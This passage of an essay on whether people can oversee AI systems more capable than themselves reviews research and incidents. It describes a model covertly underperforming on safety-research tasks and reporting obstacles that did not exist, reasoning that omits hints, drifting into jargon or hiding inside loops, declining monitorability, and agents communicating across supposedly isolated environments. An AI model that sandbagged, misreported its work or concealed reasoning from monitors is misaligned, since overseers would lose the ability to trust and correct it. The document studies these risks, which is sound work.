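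Researchers can partly get around this by using a weak model to judge a stronger one, while people or programs that know the answer keep score. By varying the gap in ability, they can see whether oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 with four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Extending that trend to people who oversee far more capable systems assumes that people respond to debate as weak models do, which the results of Carro and colleagues give reason to doubt.

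The mistakes in these experiments also differ from the ones that matter most to the scenario. Advice was wrong in 10% to 100% of cases across the experiments, because studying rare errors would take thousands of trials. A reviewer at work may see one serious error a year. In most advice studies, the experimenters chose errors without looking for ones that reviewers would miss, which are the errors to expect if the goal assumption is true. Debate experiments are closer to the scenario, since one side does its best to defend a wrong answer, but the debaters had only a few hundred words.

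Professionals have some advantages over participants in a laboratory. They can ask a colleague, order another test or wait, and they are accountable for the result. But they also have more cases, less time and have had longer to get used to trusting the machine. It isn't obvious which differences matter more, so the percentages above are poor predictors of how often a particular hospital or bank will catch an error.

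Laboratory failures are better evidence about harder decisions than laboratory successes are. If doctors overlook a system's collapse on a task they can do unaided, there is little reason to expect them to notice it on one they can't. By contrast, when a judge can find the truth about a story from verified quotations, that success shows only that debate can convey a fact somebody could look up. The case for the dialysis contract may rest on forecasts that nobody can check that way, and the hospital will never see how the contracts it turned down would have worked out. It could test the manager on plans from past years in which its own experts had inserted flaws, but that would measure only how well she catches mistakes that someone at the hospital already understands.

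## Whether a model's stated reasoning can be read and believed

To catch mistakes that nobody at the hospital understands yet, the manager would have to learn something from the purchasing system itself. The easiest part to read is its chain of thought, which developers already depend on. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

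Researchers measure the legibility and faithfulness of a chain of thought separately, because a clear text can leave out the model's real reasons, and a model could also record all of them in a shorthand that no person can read. If models reliably wrote legible and faithful reasoning about decisions too complex for people to check unaided, that would be strong evidence against the communication assumption.

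### Hints that go unmentioned

A model's answer results from calculations involving billions of numbers, so nobody can simply compare its causes with the chain of thought. In the hint test, experimenters get around this by adding a known cause to the question, such as a remark that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. If the model answers B because of this cue but its written reasoning never mentions the cue, the reasoning is unfaithful on that point.

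In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials of this kind on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and physics, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When the instructions said only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, although Qwen had only 57 trials in the main experiment. When a follow-up message asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

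Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the data support a weaker claim. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those where the hint had no effect, and leaving out a hint that had no effect doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified answer to a question about what GDP stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, which counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint.

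Mehta's breakdown of outcomes allows a better estimate. When models weren't told to report hints, they gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint in 382 of 3,819 trials (10%). They would probably have made some of those mistakes without the hint. But the software that checked for mentions counted phrases as common as "note that", so it may have missed some cases where the model didn't mention the hint.

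The 99.4% figure is also weak evidence, because the question was still in the conversation during the follow-up. A "yes" shows only that the model could find the hint when asked to look. Mehta also lists 317 of the 382 silent cases as denials in the follow-up, which is consistent with 99.4% only if those models admitted seeing the hint but denied that it influenced them.

Asking for more openness had mixed results. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment, but the models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The software may again have miscounted, because it searched for words such as "hint" and would have counted "I found no hints" as a report. In a further experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%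 with the same instruction, and the models chose the hinted answer 53.2% of the time, up from 29.5%. The questions differed between the conditions, which could explain part of the change. If the rest is real, telling a system to report everything that might influence it could strengthen those influences.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) has cleaner evidence, though on older models. Some of its hints gave the right answer, so the rise in accuracy shows roughly how often the model used them. The problems came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The accuracy figures below exclude wrongly formatted answers, which made up more than a quarter of Gemini's.

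| Model | Correct hint | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Leaked answer | 17.5% | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | User suggests the answer | 17.5% | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | User suggests it as an equation | 17.5% | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | User suggests the answer | 68.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | User suggests it as an equation | 68.5% | 75.3% | 78.1% |

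The leaked answer must have changed GPT-4o's result on about half of the problems, and the model's reasoning hardly ever mentioned it. The models mentioned hints much more often when the hints were equations, and those hints helped them much less. This is probably because a model can copy a plain answer without writing anything about it, but has to work an equation out, and the working appears in the text. If so, a chain of thought is most trustworthy about steps that the model can't complete without writing them down. It would probably show a long calculation of next year's demand for gloves, but might not show a bias towards the supplier the manager is known to like. In Mehta's trials, models followed hints about what a user believed more often than any other kind, and mentioned them less than half of the time.

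In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were described as safety research, a result that resembles an unplanned hint test. The model completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% when the same kind of task was labeled differently. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of those sessions contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them. The model sometimes briefly expressed an ethical doubt in its text, and its work tended to be poorer when it did.

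The stated reasoning may contain no decision because the model made one without writing it down, or because no single step amounted to a decision, in which case the text left nothing out. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, said there was no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model regarded the tasks as dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Either way, a reviewer would have read the reasoning, found nothing alarming and accepted bad work.

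### Text that drifts from ordinary language

Models first learn to write from human text, so their reasoning starts out in ordinary language. Later training does little to keep it there. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes whatever writing came before the right answers more likely. The reward is the same whether or not a person could follow the steps.

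Some models' written reasoning has already drifted from ordinary English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which found words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than usual in the reasoning of OpenAI models. The models used these words in several senses, and readers had trouble telling which was meant. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* notes that some Chinese models reason in a mixture of English and Chinese, while others develop their own jargon. The chains of thought are still readable, since most of the words around the unusual ones are English.

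Companies also have a financial reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because they pay for the computing power used to write it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which shorter reasoning gave worse answers, along with methods that compress the reasoning while trying to recover the lost accuracy. If those methods succeed, they will remove steps that the model doesn't need but that a weaker reader may need to follow the reasoning.

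Some researchers measure legibility by asking people, or a strong AI judge, whether they can follow the text, which can hide this problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* points out that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model can fill in, in which case a strong judge would call the reasoning clear.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning, without relying on anyone's opinion. The researchers cut off the reasoning before the answer, hide the original problem, and ask a reader model to guess where the reasoning is heading. In one example, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, and the reader should arrive at 54. Models also guess from their own reasoning. If a model did this much better than other readers, that would suggest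 it was using a private shorthand. The purchasing manager needs more than an argument that can be followed. A reader could correctly predict that a plan will end in a five-year contract without knowing whether the argument for the contract is sound.

Training can also make a model's solutions easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. People with limited time also became better at judging the solutions. But the strong model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the answer right, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept, and people became worse at catching those. So training a model to satisfy a checker can mislead readers unless the model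 is also trained to be correct. A hospital might accept somewhat worse plans so that its staff could check them, but a rival hospital might not.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Models could stop needing a chain of thought. A network has a fixed number of layers, so if a problem needs more processing than they provide, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a line of thought that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers would have to write something down at least nine times along the way, and each note gives a reader a chance to notice something wrong. A model that could run all 1,000 layers in one pass would not have to write anything until it had finished.

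*AI 2027* describes the fullest form of latent reasoning, in which lists of numbers replace the written steps. Each list may be thousands of numbers long and can carry much more information than a word, so the model may reason better. For this reason, some researchers expect competition to push companies towards this form of reasoning, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). People such as the purchasing manager would then get a plan and a file of numbers, with no text to assess for legibility or faithfulness.

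A milder form is called "recurrent depth" or a "looped transformer". The model runs its data through some of its layers several times before it writes the next fragment. A network with four layers might use them in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, giving it eight layers of processing. It still writes as it goes, but it does more processing between fragments.

At least one leading model appears to work this way. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported the design in September 2026, and Hashim traces the claim to one anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it, but replied that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.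 Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still treated the design as a rumour a few days later and questioned whether looping hides reasoning at all. In the 1,000-layer illustration, doubling a model from 100 layers to 200 would cut the necessary notes from nine to four. That would be a real loss, but the model would still have to write down some of its reasoning, and a developer could produce the same loss by building a network with twice as many layers.

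Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could increase the looping until nobody could monitor the chain of thought, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report. The report also cites The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

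Astral Codex Ten argues that nobody can yet train a model to work through a long problem without words, because models learn to reason from human writing. Extra loops also take computing power that could be used for more written steps. Both obstacles depend on the present state of research, though, and a company that overcame them would have a commercial reason to use the result.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any change in design. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what goes into its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating, though OpenAI found no sign that it conceals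 reasoning inside unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, which may be right, but a less monitorable model could also receive fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI's system card for a later model, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in monitorability in some tests. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of observation.

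The trend also appears at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This fits the pattern in the hint tests. If a chain of thought is most reliable about the steps a model has to write down, it will cover less of the reasoning as models can do more without writing. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to looping.

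### Messages between AI agents

When several agents share a job, a reviewer also has to understand the messages they send each other. The clearest known case of such messages drifting from English dates from 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The drift occurred when both programs kept learning from the deals they struck with each other, because their reward depended on the deal and not on the wording. The researchers solved this by letting only one of the two learn. Press reports then exaggerated the episode into a story about Facebook shutting down machines that had invented a secret language.

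Recent reports about language-model agents mostly concern whom they contact. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* says OpenAI disclosed that its models had communicated across environments that were supposed to be isolated. That is a failure of containment, and the report does not mention any private language. *AI 2027* does describe agents whose messages older systems can't read, but it is fiction.

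The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because developers who train groups of agents for long periods and reward only the result create the same pressure that Lewis and colleagues found. Developers could check whether the agents' language is drifting by adapting the test of cut-off reasoning. They would give an outside reader the first half of an exchange and ask what the agents will do next. Drift would show up as the reader's predictions getting worse during training while the agents still understood each other.

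### Turning internal activity into words

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, people can try to read the numbers inside the network instead. This field is called interpretability, and for years its most ambitious aim was a complete account of how a model works. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the attempts. Researchers first looked for single neurons (the network's basic units) that stood for single concepts, but found few. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 meant "chair". By 2025 this approach had also disappointed them. Teams that mapped the combinations in the same model got different maps, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or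 unrelated to religion. For practical work, such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and it now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text, which is a more modest goal.

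*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a translator. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One takes a list of numbers from inside that model and describes it in words. The other tries to recreate the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of their information. The descriptions became more informative during training and began to include, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In a test where AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, agents with the translator did better than those without it.

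This is better than asking a model to explain itself, because the translation has to pass a check against the numbers. But the words may still not mean what a reader thinks they mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Like Facebook's two bargaining programs, the two halves of the translator could end up using some word in a private way and still pass the check. The researchers therefore compared their main findings with results from other methods. Scale is also a problem, because each translation covers the model's activity at only one point. A system that writes 4,000 pages passes through millions of points, so someone must decide which ones to read. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are already based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says that they are not reliable enough to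 be a primary line of defence.

*A narrowing window to understand AI*, a June 2026 article in *Science* by Eric Horvitz and West, has a title that fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have measured about written reasoning in their latest models. Lindsey's priorities are a bet that people can find another way to understand AI before written reasoning stops being useful for that purpose. Translation has so far worked well enough to help investigators who already suspect something, which is easier than warning people who don't.

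Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on a full account of neural networks too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that earlier researchers misread their main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Goodfire's early estimate for one model, Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls the work an important advance but objects that enthusiasts compared the 90% with an older figure of 1.7% that measured something different. Even an accurate 90% would leave most of the problem unsolved, because knowing each neuron's job wouldn't tell people why the model gave a particular answer.

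The same goes for a perfect translation if it uses concepts the reader lacks. Researchers have begun to study this problem by teaching chess players ideas taken from a machine. So it is worth testing the reader as well as the text. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone responsible for a safety decision about frontier AI should have to explain it, reason about it, predict how the system will behave, challenge the case for the decision and revise their view when the facts change. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The paper includes tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet. The hospital could try a simple version before Friday by asking the manager how the plan would change if the price of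 the antibiotic doubled, then running the system again with the new price. If her prediction was badly wrong, she would know that she had not understood the plan, however clear its reasoning had seemed.

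## Games and mathematics, where results outran understanding

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. For some years afterwards, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They won by knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. Then the programs improved until people had almost nothing to add. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, most games now end in a draw.

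The evidence for this decline comes from tournaments and players' experience rather than controlled trials, so nobody can date it exactly. But a decline is expected when a system improves and its reviewer does not.

In chess and Go, the rules give the machine the same goal as every other player, and the result shows who won. Games therefore provide little evidence about the goal assumption. They are more useful for testing the communication assumption, because researchers can measure whether people learn anything from a machine whose reasons they cannot follow.

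### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional play changed afterwards, using more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. The study scored each move with KataGo, another program that plays better than any person. If KataGo's choice gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

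The scores stayed almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. These new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo and only 0.09 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had improved too.

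Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. This does not rule out memorisation, because a player who half-remembered the program's advice might choose its second-best move. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. But Go players can memorise patterns for one corner of the board and reuse them in a new position, so this does not rule out memorisation either. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Together, the tests make it likely that players learned something more general than a list of moves.

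There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, though the timing makes another cause hard to believe. The players also trained with programs much like the one that scored them, so some of the measured improvement may come from playing more like those programs rather than playing better.

AlphaGo's moves came without explanations. But after similar programs became public in 2017, players could try any move, see the program's evaluation change within seconds, and repeat this thousands of times. The hospital's purchasing manager, by contrast, sees one plan a year. The professionals became better players, but they still could not check the machines, which remained far stronger.

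### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford tried a more direct method in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself, for concepts that people lacked. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the internal numbers of AlphaZero's neural network, and looked for directions associated with the program's plans over several moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and only if another AI system could learn it from examples.

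They then gave four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, puzzles that illustrated three or four of these concepts. The players first solved the puzzles unaided. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations beside them, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

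| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | about 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. All of them improved, but the total gain was only 11 puzzles. The last set may have been easier than the first, and no other grandmasters attempted it without the lesson.

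One AlphaZero plan advanced a pawn near its own king to gain space. The grandmaster who studied it called the idea "not natural" but could explain what it achieved. That player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space above material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because it left the opponent a pawn ahead. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

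The study is evidence against the strong form of the communication assumption, that no human can grasp machine concepts, because people learned at least some of them. However, the researchers had discarded the concepts that another AI system could not learn from examples, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The people who learned the concepts were also among the best players in the world, and could work them out from examples without a verbal explanation. A hospital would have to find purchasers with comparable skill and a supply of practice plans with known answers.

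### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to trust an argument without learning to think like its author. The checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The best-known one at present is Lean, which is also a programming language for writing proofs.

A Lean user might begin by defining an even number as 2 times some whole number, then prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof adds 2*j* and 2*k* to get 2(*j* + *k*), which is even because *j* + *k* is a whole number. Lean breaks this into much smaller steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one and rejects the proof if there is any gap. The procedure is the same whether the proof has three lines or three million, and regardless of who or what wrote it. Checking a proof is routine even though finding it may take years, just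 as multiplying two numbers is easier than recovering them from their product.

Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to read the proof. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is short enough for people to inspect, and they can also run the proof through a second checker written by someone else.

People still have to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the user has declared the numbers to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because that system has no negative numbers. Lean can therefore certify a theorem about subtraction that means something different from what a reader expects. Similarly, if someone had carelessly defined "even" so that every number qualified, Lean would accept the proof about sums, but the proof would be worthless.

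Readers must also check the axioms a proof relies on, which Lean can list. Floris van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) describes a project to state the classification of finite simple groups in Lean years before anyone could formalise its proof. To get round the missing proofs, the project added an axiom that makes any statement count as proved. This placeholder was sensible and openly declared, but a finished proof that relied on it would prove nothing.

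### Four results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. The official description set out four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the question. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved C and D, which say that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

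Nobody could have followed those messages as they were sent, but nobody needed to, because anyone can run the Lean check. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, this means mathematicians don't have to take the company's word. People must make sure that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one they set out to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Here that means comparing it with a description of a few pages, instead of following a paper that Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* puts at 166 pages. The comparison matters because someone who heard only that the equations "blow up" might not realise that this proof needs an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without an outside force in November.

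The proof was also partly familiar to people. OpenAI describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so experts had some idea of the approach before the machine completed the proof.

The second case needs much less reading. Rotating a globe moves every point except those on its axis. The axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation, a part of the space that the operation maps into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of operation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must have an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones, a single point and the whole space. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that proves the answer is no by constructing an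 operator without one. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), a Polish news report, outlines the method. Claude combined larger and larger finite spaces, using operations that reduce everything to zero if repeated often enough, and made small adjustments so that the sequence approached the desired operator.

Any specialist can read five pages, but a short proof is not necessarily reliable. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* describes a 13-page paper from 2023 in which Per Enflo, a leading expert on the problem, argued for the opposite answer to Claude's. Claude's paper came with a formal version that passed proof checkers, which is a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

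In the third case, machines confirmed a theorem that people had already proved. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem that classifies them takes a few lines to state once the terms are defined. Its proof, according to Scientific American, runs to some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. A participant in a Lean community (2024) discussion thought it hopeless for people to formalise a proof of that length, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalised it in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, that dividing the proof among specialists had left in the published arguments.

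The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is the most extreme case. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge released a four-page explanation and 17 million lines of Lean. The work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. At the purchasing manager's two minutes a page, reading them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years.

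### A machine's proof that people rebuilt

Another result from the same autumn concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had come to assume that no method could be substantially faster. They assumed the same of the standard method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

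Claude found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and without further human input the model developed an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them. Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two computer scientists in September. Before publishing in early October, they worked out why it succeeded and rewrote it. They replaced one of Claude's steps with methods already known in their field, because these were sufficient and made the links to other problems clearer. They added a version that answers queries one at a time and left out algorithms with slightly better exponents because these were much more complicated. Lean checked the main results only after the paper was complete.

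The resulting idea is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers but needs only some entries of the answer. A known method from the early 1980s calculates all the entries by splitting the task into a branching tree of smaller tasks. The new algorithm skips every branch that no needed entry depends on, and most of the proof shows that this saves enough work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other formulas and failed, but Claude's algorithm used a formula that made it work. The experts therefore already had most of the concepts they needed, which helps explain how they could absorb the result in weeks. Others soon shortened the argument further in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

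The speedup has little practical value. For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's hidden overheads are enormous. The algorithm is useful mainly for what people learn from it, so accepting slightly worse exponents for a clearer proof sacrificed almost nothing. By contrast, a hospital that chose a clearer purchasing plan over a better one might spend more or run short of supplies.

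This case is evidence against the communication assumption in its weak form, at least for arguments of this size. Two leading specialists took several weeks to understand the algorithm, with Claude available to help them. If they had needed to act on it within a few days, they could have checked that it was correct but probably not understood it.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most work in physics has no equivalent of Lean, but a calculation with a definite answer can still be repeated. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and ordinary software, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

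The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts also found faults in other leading physics benchmarks when they re-graded them. The experiments on human reviewers used a reliable answer key, so a reviewer who disagreed with it was wrong. Here the best available people wrote the key, and Astra's answers were more reliable than theirs.

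Disagreements were still useful because they showed the specialists which calculations to repeat. Agreements got less scrutiny, so if a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, it would have counted as a success. They were unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, because the answers were numbers too specific to guess, but some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems and could have picked up a shared error from those tools.

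The problems were chosen for having definite answers, but the wording of some still caused trouble. The only one Astra missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution relied on a somewhat playful reading of the question. Chandra and colleagues also found two other questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and had to accept more than one answer.

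They add that a definite calculation appears only late in research. Before that, a physicist must find a theory worth examining, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something calculable. In their experience, current agents are poor at judging which questions are interesting and at switching to an easier one when stuck. They admit they can't quantify this. The 3SUM result is a partial counterexample, since Claude started with one problem and ended up solving a far more important one.

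### What mathematicians say they lose

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that working through a proof line by line should give a person a deep understanding of why the result is true. Kontorovich accepted that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved, since the computer checks proofs much more strictly than a person does, but did not yet understand the proof: "I have to do the work." Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Institute, expected that reaching a real understanding would be long and difficult.

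The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, likewise says that a proof should provide both certainty and understanding. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field that mathematicians need to use results well and ask new questions. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further, calling human understanding the product of mathematics and theorems and proofs its residue. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*, Alpöge describes a different loss, that of "a principal guiding light", meaning the problem itself, which had given direction to other work.

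These are mathematicians' values and fears, and nobody has measured a decline in understanding. The 3SUM case shows that experts can recover understanding when they try, but whether they will try is less certain. The mathematician David Bessis asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) what incentive anyone would have to make sense of a big result after an AI user had announced it in a casual tweet. Lean proofs are also long and pedantic, unlike the papers mathematicians write for each other, according to the same article. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of a related result about fluids the most horrendous he had read.

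Understanding also has a practical use that a certificate lacks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams know why their algorithm works, so they can identify its limits. It needs one part of the problem to be much smaller than the others, and it doesn't speed up finding four numbers that add up to zero. They can also list dozens of other problems it speeds up. Someone with only the Lean file would know that the certified theorems were true, but would have to start again when the question changed.

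### Decisions without a specification

A proof checker lets people rely on reasoning they have not followed, which is what the hospital wants to do with its 4,000 pages. It works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to know before they see the answer. Even for them, stating it can be harder than proving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem whose proof was straightforward, though it would have filled hundreds of pages. It was harder to sense that something like it should be true and to find the definitions needed to state it.

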